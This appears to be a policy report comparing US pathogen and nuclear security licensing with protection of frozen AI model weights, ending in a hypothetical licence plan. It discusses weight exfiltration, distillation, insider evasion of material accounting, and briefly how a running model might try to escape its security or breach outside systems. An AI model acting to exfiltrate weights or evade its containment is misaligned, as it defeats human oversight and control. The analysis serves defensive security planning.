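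The NRC quotes its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, as saying the changes would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security". The agency points out that reactors with something worth attacking would still have to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise the design basis threat at all times. It also argues that licensees have mature training programs, in which guards have consistently shown they can do the job.

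The two sides disagree partly about what counts as weakening. A plant that replaced two guards with a better alarm system might be just as secure, but the present minimum would prevent a plant with only ten responders from doing so. The critics are right, though, that owners could remove more protection before the NRC had checked their reasoning. The proposal also does not require owners to spend any of the savings on other security.

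Reactor guards built their good record under rules that required frequent drills and a fixed minimum number of responders, so the record does not show how well they would perform without those rules. The NRC raised a related problem when it asked the public whether relaxations based on existing plants' performance should also apply to new plants, which have no record yet.

Under the proposal, the NRC would rely more on inspections to find mistakes in licensees' evaluations. Less than three months before publishing the proposal, the NRC voted to halve the resources for security inspections. Either change might be reasonable alone, but together they are riskier, because licensees would make more of the difficult judgements and inspectors would have less time to check them.

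On July 17, the NRC extended the July 27 deadline for comments on the proposal (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). No final rule appears to have been issued by early October. The executive order behind the proposal called for final rules within 18 months, or by late November 2026. Under the proposal, the new rule would take effect 30 days after publication, and licensees would have 180 days to comply.

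## Inspecting the holder and acting on failures

CDC and USDA inspectors may inspect a registered laboratory without warning and copy any record about its select agents. The NRC stages mock attacks on reactors and stations its own staff at them. Both systems also rely on holders to report their own mistakes, which some have failed to do.

### Laboratory inspections and records

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections, some announced and some not. CDC did 119 alone, USDA did 24 alone, and the two did 53 together. The total includes visits to new applicants and to holders that wanted to add a laboratory, so most holders did not necessarily have a routine inspection that year.

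Much of an inspection consists of reading records. Under the rules in the eCFR, a holder must keep these for three years:

- an inventory of agents in long-term storage, including where each one is, who took it out, when they returned it and what they used it for;
- a log of everyone who entered an area containing agents, with the date, the time and the name of any escort;
- a written explanation of any discrepancy.

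An inspector who compares the freezer's sign-out records with the building's entry log might find that somebody signed out a vial on a day when the log does not show them in the building.

The inventory must give the current amount of each toxin, but for living agents it gives only the number of containers, and it can leave out cultures in daily use. A thief could therefore thaw a vial of plague bacteria, take a drop, put the vial back and grow as much as he wanted, and every vial would still be there at the next count.

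An inventory check also can't reveal the theft of material that was never recorded. In February 2009 the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick stopped most of its pathogen work after a spot check found vials that were not in its database. By June its staff had found more than 9,000 of them. In 2014 government scientists clearing out a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. The January 2024 proposal in the Federal Register would add a requirement to report such discoveries.

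A holder that discovers a theft or loss must tell the program and the police immediately, even if it has already recovered the agent, and file a fuller report within seven days. In 2024 the program received no reports of theft and nine of losses. One holder found its missing agent after reporting it. The program attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying a vial without updating the inventory. That explanation is probably right in most cases, but a laboratory would likely reach the same conclusion if an insider had taken the vial.

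There were also 273 reports of releases, which include needlestick injuries and spills as well as escapes from the laboratory. Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that did not know what was in a sample, sent 190 of them. In all, 945 people received medical checks or treatment, and none fell ill.

By comparison, HHS and USDA told Congress that they had received 83 reports of theft, loss or release in almost four years, from February 2003 to the end of 2006. Laboratories may just be reporting more of their accidents, so the increase does not show that they have become more dangerous. The earlier total omits at least one serious infection from that period, because the university concerned did not report it until 2007.

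After each yearly drill of its plans, a holder must record what the drill tested, what went wrong and how it corrected the problem. But the holder designs the drill, and no rule requires an outside team to try to steal something, so a laboratory could meet the requirement with an easy exercise that its staff expect.

The only figures the Federal Select Agent Program has published for 2025 are on how fast it writes inspection reports. It issued 164 final reports, each taking an average of 19 working days. In two cases it also sent an urgent notice, which it uses for violations that pose an immediate threat or indicate systemic problems.

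### Reactor inspections

The NRC's resident inspectors work full time at operating reactors. They focus mainly on safety, but they are on site often enough to notice a broken gate or an unstaffed post. Security specialists, mostly from the NRC's regional offices, do the detailed security inspections.

The NRC grades most reactor findings by colour, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red. It grades violations at fuel plants, and some at reactors, from severity level IV (least serious) to level I (most serious). The public can learn that a reactor has a security finding above green, but not what the finding is, because the details could help an attacker.

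The 2025 figures come from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, and the 2015 figures come from Tabirian (2016), *NRC’s 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings*. Both sets of figures cover reactors and the fuel plants that hold weapons-usable uranium.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security inspections | 242 | 162 |
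| Of these, mock-attack inspections | 22 | 18 |
| Findings | 138 | 64 |
| Findings above the lowest grades | 2 | 2 |

Findings from NRC security inspections fell by 48% between 2024 and 2025. The NRC attributes this largely to fewer problems with cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and to its move towards more risk-based inspection. But in June 2025 it also told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant was performing badly, and a lapse in government funding then stopped routine security inspections for six weeks. Both would reduce the number of findings even if security stayed the same, so the fall is weak evidence that security improved.

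Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at reactors, from 26 inspections. The 53 checks of security plan changes produced none.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests each reactor and each of the two fuel plants with a mock attack every three years. Its inspectors walk around the site and play through attacks on a model of it. They then design scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of US special operations forces. Mock attackers carry out the scenarios with simulated weapons and explosives. One shift of guards fights them while another protects the plant as usual. At a reactor, the attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the fuel. At a fuel plant, they may also try to steal uranium.

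Each inspection normally includes two exercises. Of the 33 held in 2025, the NRC judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In the marginal exercise, the mock attackers destroyed part of a target set before the guards stopped them. An exercise is ineffective if the plant fails to show that its defence works. The NRC judged eight exercises ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year.

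The record was much worse in the 1990s, when an earlier NRC program found significant weaknesses at 27 of 57 plants. The two programs used different attackers and different scoring, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but plants seem to have improved.

The NRC graded all eight recent failures green, meaning "very low security significance". This may be because a plant has to compensate promptly for a serious weakness, for instance by posting extra guards. But a plant can therefore fail to repel a mock attack and still have only green findings on its public record.

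The exercises are also easier than a real attack in one respect, because the plant knows when to expect them. It needs the notice to bring in a second shift of guards and make sure nobody fires a real bullet.

The choice of mock attackers matters too. In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association hired Wackenhut to run the mock adversary force, although the company also supplied the guards at about half of US reactors. Critics objected that Wackenhut would be testing itself. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest in the exercises.

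After the 2026 to 2028 round, the NRC plans to stop running its own mock attacks and instead observe one exercise that the licensee conducts. The aim is for plants to find their own weaknesses. A licensee has good reason to look for them in private, but less reason to choose the hardest scenario when the regulator is watching. The NRC has not finished planning the change, and how well the exercise tests a plant's security will depend largely on whether the NRC keeps control of the scenario.

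### Material accounting

A fuel plant can measure its uranium, whereas a laboratory cannot usefully weigh its bacteria. At intervals, roughly every six months for weapons-usable uranium, the plant takes a physical inventory and compares the result with its books:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Say a plant starts with 800.0 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 300.0 and ships 280.0, including measured waste. It should have 820.0 kilograms left. If it finds 818.8, the inventory difference is 1.2 kilograms.

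Some of that could be measurement error. If the standard error is 0.4 kilograms for each stock count and 0.2 kilograms each for receipts and shipments, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.63 kilograms.

Under NRC accounting rules, a discrepancy of three standard errors, here 1.9 kilograms, triggers an investigation. The missing 1.2 kilograms would not trigger one. Measurement error alone would produce a shortfall of 1.2 kilograms or more about 3% of the time.

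This plant would almost certainly notice the loss of 5 kilograms in one period. But an insider who took 1 kilogram every six months would have only about an 8% chance of triggering an investigation each time. After two and a half years he would have 5 kilograms, the Category I threshold, and roughly a two-in-three chance of having avoided one.

The plant could detect the loss much more reliably by also tracking the running total. Over the five periods, the shortfall would be about 5 kilograms, almost six times its standard error of about 0.85 kilograms. The standard error would be this small because the error in each closing count cancels out when the same count becomes the next opening stock. A scale that always reads slightly wrong can also produce a growing total, so the plant would still have to work out whether the cause was theft or a faulty scale.

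An insider can also falsify the figures. If he takes 1.2 kilograms and records an extra 1.2 kilograms as waste, the books balance. Measuring the waste independently guards against this. Even a large, genuine difference between the books and the measured stock may have an innocent cause, such as uranium stuck in the pipes. Investigators never agreed on what happened to the uranium missing from the NUMEC plant in Pennsylvania in the 1960s.

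Reactor operators mostly count fuel as whole items, which is simpler, but they can still lose track of it. In 2000 the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut discovered that two spent fuel rods were missing. They had dropped out of its records around 1980 and had probably gone to a waste site by mistake. The NRC fined the company $288,000. In 2025 the agency inspected material accounting at reactors 25 times and made two findings.

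### Penalties

The 2002 law on select agents allows fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustment for inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration is punishable by up to five years in prison. Possessing any biological agent without a peaceful purpose is punishable by up to ten years, under a provision described in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015), a review by a CDC scientist.

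The Federal Select Agent Program usually tries to get a holder to fix the problem first. A holder with systemic failings can agree to a voluntary corrective action plan, under which the program gives technical help and monitors progress. A holder that declines has 30 days to fix the failings, after which it risks suspension or revocation of its registration. In 2024 two holders were on such plans, one of them since 2020. The program suspended or revoked no registrations that year. It referred one holder to USDA's enforcement office for failures in its inventory and records, and notified the FBI of 14 matters, including the nine losses, a trespasser and a suspicious email.

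The NRC can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or change, suspend or revoke a licence. An order to stop matters more than a fine, because a few days of shutdown can cost the operator of a large reactor more in lost revenue than the fine for most violations.

### Four failures

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to *Brucella* bacteria. Blood tests later showed that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The rules required the university to report both incidents, but it did not do so at the time. It reported the first in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, asked for its records under Texas's public information law. CDC then suspended all of the university's select agent work. Its inspectors found that people without federal approval had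 had access to agents and that the university could not account for some vials. Earlier routine inspections had not found the infection. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

In May 2018 a flood damaged the steam plant that sterilised waste water from the Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, and the laboratory switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors found in June 2019 that the new system had mechanical problems and that staff were not following some safety procedures. CDC halted the laboratory's select agent work in July. The laboratory resumed some of it in November and the rest the following spring. The Army said that no pathogen had escaped. The inspection worked, although the failures it found mainly concerned accidental release rather than theft.

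In March 2007 a former security manager wrote to warn the NRC that guards were sleeping at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC, which had resident inspectors at the plant throughout, passed the allegation to the operator, Exelon. Exelon said it could find no evidence. A guard named Kerry Beal then filmed colleagues asleep in the room where they were supposed to be ready to respond to an attack. He gave the video to a New York television station, which contacted the NRC in September. The NRC sent a special inspection team, and in 2009 it proposed a $65,000 fine. Exelon ended its contract with Wackenhut, which employed the guards, and brought security in house.

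In December 2022, a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse held a laboratory with thousands of vials, some possibly containing HIV and malaria, according to ABC30's *Man found guilty on 12 counts for running illegal biolab in Reedley* (2026). Prosecutors said the company had moved from Fresno and changed its name to escape a lawsuit. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* (2026) reports that its operator, Jia Bei Zhu, claimed to be someone else when he met CDC and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials in May 2023.

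Zhu was arrested in October 2023 on charges of selling medical test kits without authorisation and lying to the FDA about his identity and his control of the companies (Insurance Journal, *Owner of California Biolab Charged With Mislabeling, Lacking Permits*, 2023). In May 2026 a jury convicted him on all 12 counts. Nine were for wire fraud or conspiracy to commit it, and the other three concerned medical devices and false statements (The Business Journal, *Federal jury convicts Reedley biolab figure in COVID test fraud scheme*, 2026). According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, he had fraudulently sold more than a million Covid-19 tests for nearly $4 million. Reedley's city manager told the Fresno Chamber that nobody had yet brought charges over the pathogens.

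One reason may be that CDC reported no select agents at the site. If there were none, the laboratory did not need to register, however dangerous its other contents were. But CDC relied on the container labels and did not test the samples, and a congressional committee later criticised it for this. In 2025 two California congressmen introduced a bill to strengthen federal oversight of high-containment laboratories. Early in 2026 police found another suspected laboratory, linked to Zhu, at a house in Las Vegas.

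| Case | Safeguard that failed | Who noticed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas A&M | Reporting by the holder | Campaign group | Work suspended, $1 million payment |
| Fort Detrick | Waste treatment and safety procedures | CDC inspectors | Work suspended for months |
| Peach Bottom | Guards, then the follow-up to a warning | Former manager and a guard | $65,000 proposed fine, contractor replaced |
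| Reedley | No system covered the site | City official | Conviction for fraud, not for the pathogens |

Official inspectors uncovered only one of the four cases. This makes inspectors look less effective than they are, because problems they find early rarely become famous. But more frequent inspections might not have caught the other three. Inspectors will probably not find guards asleep during a visit the guards expect, and they will not visit a laboratory they do not know exists.

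At Peach Bottom, the NRC had the right information six months early but asked the company to check it. A regulator that receives a complaint about a holder needs to investigate at least some of it independently, particularly if the answer would embarrass managers. The select agent program's two inspector general hotlines have received no more than five reports a year since 2015, which could mean that there is little to report or that people are afraid to report it.

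### What the rules cost

The best-known measurement of the burden on laboratories is a 2010 study by Dias, Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, and compared the counts with research funding. *Biosecurity laws hobble research* (Grant) reports the anthrax figures, and *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* (Graber) reports the Ebola figures. The last two columns are calculated by division.

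| Agent | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |

The total number of papers rose because funding rose much more. More researchers joined the field, but they left it faster than researchers in the study's comparison group, who worked on an unregulated bacterium. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research and shrank in some anthrax research.

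The rules should not be blamed for the whole increase in cost per paper, because the government greatly increased its spending on these pathogens at the same time, after the anthrax letters. Some of the money went to new buildings or vaccine development, which produce fewer papers per dollar than basic research, and the extra projects may have been less productive than those already funded. The study could not separate these effects from the burden of the rules, and it did not try to measure any benefit to security.

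Researchers' accounts suggest that the security rules were a burden. Some told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took and that research money was being spent on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at Fort Detrick, told Grant that a newcomer needed about a month to get into a maximum-containment laboratory in 1998. By 2010 it took six to nine months to get into even the less strict laboratory used for training. Some of that delay came from the Army's additional rules. Casman thought the easiest saving would be to cut paperwork, such as records of the exact volume of each sample moved between containers.

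Morse reports more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 approved people at the end of 2012, far more than at the end of 2024. Changes to the list of agents explain part of the fall, and some laboratories may also have decided that the agents were not worth the trouble. The fall may be a loss for research, but it also leaves fewer places from which the agents could be stolen.

The nuclear industry's trade association says additional reactor security after September 2001 cost more than $2 billion. The figure comes from an interested party and includes measures that companies might have taken anyway.

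### What the absence of thefts can show

Very little. Serious misuse of a pathogen from an American laboratory was already rare before the present rules. If the 2001 letters came from one, as the FBI concluded, that makes perhaps one such attack in the 20 years before the rules took effect in 2003. If the rules had changed nothing and attacks continued at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the next 23 years would be

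e^(−23/20) ≈ 32%.

Even if the rules did nothing, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing no attacks since 2003. That chance would fall to 5% after about 60 years without an attack, but the calculation would still rest on a starting rate estimated from a single case.

The official count of thefts is even weaker evidence, because it includes only thefts that somebody noticed. The rules also cannot be credited with preventing all the attacks that did not happen. Morse notes a debate over whether the rules would stop a trained microbiologist from isolating many of the agents from nature, and someone who could do that would not need to steal them.

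The rules may still work. Locks and guards make theft harder, but the number of thefts doesn't show how much harder. Mock attacks are more useful for measuring this because they test the defences often enough to produce some failures. Three of the 33 exercises in 2025 were less than fully effective, and the NRC can learn more about reactor security from that result than from another year without a real attack.

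## How a weights file differs from a vial or a fuel element

Both licensing systems treat the dangerous thing as an object that sits in one place, that a thief has to carry away, and that nobody can use without having it. None of this is quite true of a file of model weights, although the file's large size gives the defender an advantage that a laboratory guarding a vial doesn't have.

### Copying

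Fuel plants rely on material accounting, which can detect the theft of a fuel element because the element is missing from the stock count. It would not detect the copying of a weights file, because the original would still be there, unchanged.

Recovering stolen plutonium ends the threat from it, but police who seize a hard drive of stolen weights can't tell how many copies the thief made first. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a language model from Meta that appeared online in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

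Model weights are more like a pathogen than like uranium, because a pathogen multiplies and a thief needs only one drop. Uranium does not multiply, and a bomb uses it up, so it makes sense for nuclear rules to depend on the amount. The NRC's general record-keeping rules in the eCFR start at one gram, far below the Category I threshold. A complete copy of a weights file is worth as much to a thief as the original, but half a file is probably worth very little, since a model missing half its numbers would be unlikely to produce a sensible sentence.

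Even so, stealing a pathogen is harder than stealing a file. The thief needs some skill and several days to grow a culture, which may die or mutate, whereas a computer can make any number of exact copies of a file.

A developer also copies its own weights. It keeps backups and may load a model in daily use onto many servers at once. A certificate that covered one location would not fit this arrangement well, but it could fit frozen weights if the developer had to delete all but one or two copies.

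### Moving two terabytes

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send it over a network is

time in seconds = size in bits / speed in bits per second

Copying a 2-terabyte weights file takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a common speed inside a data centre, and about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, which is closer to the speed of a home connection. A thief could shorten this by first rounding each weight to half a byte, which reduces the file to a quarter of its size and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

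| Speed of the outbound link | Full file, 2 terabytes | Rounded file, 0.5 terabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

A slow network link, like the barriers around a Tier 1 agent, gives the defender time to notice a theft and stop it. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, limited how fast data could leave the computers holding its weights. Its security systems can also block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was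 leaving its systems.

A low limit is practical because text is tiny compared with weights. A link of 1 megabit a second can carry about 20,000 words a second but would take half a year to transfer the full weights file. A patient thief might still succeed if nobody was watching, like the insider who takes a little uranium every six months.

Frozen weights need no outbound network link, and without one, the main way to steal them is to carry them out of the room. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Detectors at a fuel plant's exit can pick up radiation from uranium, but a drive holding stolen weights looks like any other drive, so a developer would have to keep all drives from leaving the room.

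### Using a model without taking it

A person who can send a model questions and read its answers gets much of its value without touching the file, whereas someone who wants to build a plutonium bomb has to obtain the plutonium itself. An employee who wants help breaking into a bank's computers, for example, may not need to steal the weights. The select agent definition of access, which is possession or the ability to gain possession, is therefore too narrow for a running model and would also have to include the ability to send the model queries.

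Theft still has advantages for the thief. A developer can refuse a query, record it or close the user's account, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. According to RAND, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure of its calculations) to run the stolen weights, and the weights themselves may reveal the architecture. RAND estimated in 2024 that running the model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The equipment is a bigger obstacle, since a 2-terabyte file would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That might stop a lone employee with a grudge, but not a foreign intelligence service or a company that bought the file from him.

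Distillation copies some of a model's abilities through its answers. Someone sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. A limit on outbound data would do little to prevent this because the answers are so small. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about 6 gigabytes, or 0.3% of the size of the weights file, and would take 8 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second.

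*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several tests although DeepSeek reportedly used about a tenth of the computing to train them. The report attributes this partly to distillation. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for its final training run excludes earlier research and experiments.

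Freezing a model stops people from running it to collect new answers for distillation, but they can still use answers they saved earlier. If the developer's staff spent three months using the model to write training data, another model trained on those files could gain some of its abilities, and the files may be on servers with no special protection.

People who know how the developer made the model can also make another one, if they have enough chips, data and skilled staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this knowledge has no "size defense", because an engineer who cannot memorise 2 terabytes of weights can still explain a training method in conversation. They consider some of these methods more valuable than the weights of any single model, because a rival can use them in every later model.

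Rivals may also discover the methods themselves. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued and the price of computing stayed the same, a training run that cost $78 million, the figure RAND reports for GPT-4, would cost about $10 million two years later. Guarding frozen weights therefore only delays rivals, perhaps not for long.

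Nuclear secrets differ from model weights because someone who knows how to build a bomb still needs the plutonium. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb from public information in 1976. The government classified his work, but he was still far from having a bomb.

### Deciding which files to control

Select agents are regulated by name and nuclear material by quantity, but neither method transfers easily to weights. The number of weights in a model, the obvious equivalent of quantity, is a poor guide to danger. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2024 analysis by the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of AI-generated sexual images of children. People make these with models that have well under 10 billion weights, the minimum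 for the government's category of powerful "dual-use" models when the analysis was written.

A list of names works for pathogens partly because scientists already know the organisms. In the National Academies' *Committee Findings and Conclusions*, a chapter of a 2010 report, a committee of scientists concluded that nobody could reliably predict from an organism's genes how dangerous it would be, and that only experience with it could show this. The committee therefore thought it appropriate to base the list on past experience, with the government adding a new agent once researchers had learned enough about it.

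Weights have the same problem, because nobody can reliably tell what a model can do from the numbers alone, so somebody has to test it. But a list of known dangers would work less well for weights, because every new model is in effect a new agent. The government can add an agent to its list quickly when it has to. After scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, an advisory committee voted unanimously to list it and the health department asked for an expedited rule, according to *Frequently asked questions concerning General Information*, an archived government page. Those scientists published a paper and presented their findings to the committee, whereas the only test results for an unreleased model may be the developer's own.

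Controlling a file first and testing it later would be safer. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Claude Opus 4, which it put under stricter protections before determining whether the model needed them. A licensing rule could do the same for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and lift the controls on a file if tests showed that it was harmless.

Even a good test can go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some cheap techniques can greatly improve a model after its main training. Others, such as software that helps a model use tools and work through a task in steps, don't change the weights at all. Unlike a vial of plague bacteria kept in a freezer, a weights file might be more dangerous after five years because people elsewhere have invented better ways to use it.

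Measuring how much new techniques would improve the frozen model requires running it, which would end the freeze. The developer could instead try the techniques on a similar model already in use and assume that the frozen one would improve at least as much.

A rule would also have to say when an altered file is still the same model. Under the select agent rules in the eCFR, a genetically modified agent remains a select agent. Federal criminal law goes further for smallpox and covers any virus with more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence. According to the National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended repealing that law because scientists could not meaningfully define an agent by sequence similarity alone.

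Similarity would be an even worse test for weights, because a short round of extra training can change every number slightly and leave the model behaving almost as before. It would be simpler to control every file made from controlled weights, whatever numbers it contains. A distilled model would still be a hard case, because it may contain none of the original numbers.

### Material or information

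The select agent rules control physical material. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids* explicitly states that they do not cover published gene sequences, so anyone may download the genome of the Ebola virus. The rules do cover genetic material that can produce infectious virus on its own, but a physical copy of the Ebola genome cannot, so it also falls outside them.

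The important factor, then, is how much work it takes to get from the item to a live virus. In 2010 the National Academies committee thought that building a known select agent from its sequence would be very expensive and take a high degree of skill. Someone with a weights file needs only chips and suitable software to run the model. In that respect the file is more like infectious genetic material than like a published sequence, even though it is purely information.

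The rules for classified information, including 10 CFR 95.19 on security changes, may therefore be the nearer precedent. The Atomic Energy Act makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from its creation, even if a private person works it out without access to secrets. Zhang and Henderson argue that this "born secret" rule could apply to model weights if someone could extract such information from them. They think the rule might apply only to a closed model's answers if the model has good filters. This is their reading of the law, and the rule would not cover a model whose main danger was its skill at hacking.

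The best-known case under the rule shows its limits. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article, based on public sources and interviews, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material.

Weights are easier to protect than most secrets in one respect. People have to read a secret document to use it, and can then repeat what it says, but hardly anyone needs to read the weights to use a model. RAND suggests interfaces that let staff run a model but prevent them from copying the file.

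A law on weights might also face a free speech challenge. NTIA reports that some commenters thought the First Amendment would protect the sharing of model weights, as some courts have held for software code. This protection would matter for a ban on publication, but much less for a security rule covering a developer that doesn't want to publish.

### A file that can run

Unlike bacteria or nuclear fuel, a running AI model could try to defeat the security around it. It can write and execute programs, and it may be connected to the computers that guard it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests. Laboratory and nuclear security plans are designed to stop people, so they offer little guidance on a model that might try to get out by itself.

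This problem disappears while the model is frozen, because weights on a disk don't compute anything. It returns as soon as someone runs the model, even for an hour of testing, so running the model requires stronger precautions than storing it.

Freezing one model also doesn't stop other models from reaching its weights. If a developer lets AI agents manage its servers, an agent with the right permissions could copy the frozen file or start running it. That AI agent would have access as the select agent rules define it, but no background check exists for AI agents. The simplest precaution is to keep all AI agents off the system that stores the file.

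### The case against nuclear comparisons

Much of the published debate is about whether the world needs an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to make sure that countries don't divert material to weapons. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that the two technologies are too different. The fullest version of this argument among recent critics is in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Horowitz and Kahn. They make three main points:

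- AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb.
- Controls on nuclear technology work because nobody can do without enriched uranium or plutonium, and AI has no equivalent ingredient that a few countries can withhold.
- A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even an old one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually with performance.

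To the second point, supporters of controls reply that advanced chips are such an ingredient. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The essay answers that smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, that other manufacturers will probably catch up, and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. It recommends building on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

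*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), defends a looser use of nuclear history. It argues that concepts from arms control can still improve AI safety policy, and that past arms races are a warning about how competition spreads unsafe technology.

Horowitz and Kahn also say that nuclear controls depended on a unique global consensus, which arose because people had seen what the bomb could do. But *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, from KHK RWTH Aachen, a research centre at a German university, argues that the shock of Hiroshima alone probably did not convince world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It also warns against expecting too much from simple analogies.

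The critics are persuasive about AI as a whole. No licensing system could stop every country from training capable models, and regulating every useful model like plutonium would do a lot of economic damage. Frozen weights are a much narrower case because the developer already keeps the file from everyone else. A domestic security licence also doesn't need other governments' agreement.

Frozen weights can still lose their value gradually. A model that was far ahead of its rivals when the developer froze it may be ordinary two years later, and once anyone can download an equally capable one, guarding the old file achieves almost nothing. A licence for weights would therefore need a way to end. The select agent program has one, because the law requires the government to review its list at least every two years.

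## Drafting a plan for frozen weights

No law requires a security plan for frozen weights. The plan below and its numbers are hypothetical. In this example, a developer has frozen one model, with a trillion weights in a 2-terabyte file, and a regulator must approve the plan before the developer may keep the file.

### Registering one file

> Part 1. The developer may keep two encrypted copies of the model whose SHA-256 hash appears on its certificate, one at each of two named sites. It may check that the copies are intact and replace failed drives. Except under Part 6, it may not decrypt, run, train or alter the model, or keep any other file made from it. The certificate lasts three years.

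A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so the regulator can keep it without holding anything worth stealing.

A hash can't show whether the developer has other copies. It also won't match a near copy, since rounding the weights gives a new hash and almost the same model. The certificate therefore covers every file made from the registered one.

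On the day of the freeze, an inspector watches the developer calculate the file's hash, encrypt the file and delete the working copies. The certificate also records the hash of each encrypted copy, so inspectors can later check a copy without decrypting it. Reading a 2-terabyte copy for this check takes about 67 minutes at 500 megabytes a second.

A select agent certificate covers one location, but a plan for weights may need to cover more, because a single fire could destroy a file kept at only one site. A developer that wouldn't mind losing the file should delete it, and the three-year limit makes the developer decide regularly whether the file is still worth keeping. Under the select agent rules in the eCFR, a laboratory can treat an agent as dead, and so outside the rules, if it uses a killing procedure that it has already tested for survivors. A developer could follow this model by destroying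 the drives and the key in front of an inspector, although no test would find a copy that everyone had forgotten.

### The official

> Part 2. The Responsible Official and a deputy have government security clearances. Either can stop anyone from entering a store or decrypting the file, but neither holds any part of the key. The developer needs approval to replace either of them.

The official who checks that the rules are followed can stop a decryption but cannot help carry one out, so they have no access of their own to hide.

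The closest existing model for the rest of the plan is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how an AI developer could protect its weights from the most capable governments. The draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a building meets the standard, but lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Under the hypothetical plan, the regulator instead inspects and accepts both stores.

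### Everyone who can obtain or decrypt the file

> Part 3. Twelve named people can obtain or decrypt the file: five key holders, four custodians of the drives (two at each site), one systems administrator, the official and the deputy. Nobody has two of these jobs. The government clears each person before access begins, and the developer assesses each person's suitability before and during access.

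The administrator maintains the locks, alarms and log. He has no reason to touch a drive, but he could change a door's settings to let himself in. The official and the deputy are on the list because they can enter the stores. Repair workers don't need clearance if a custodian stays with them.

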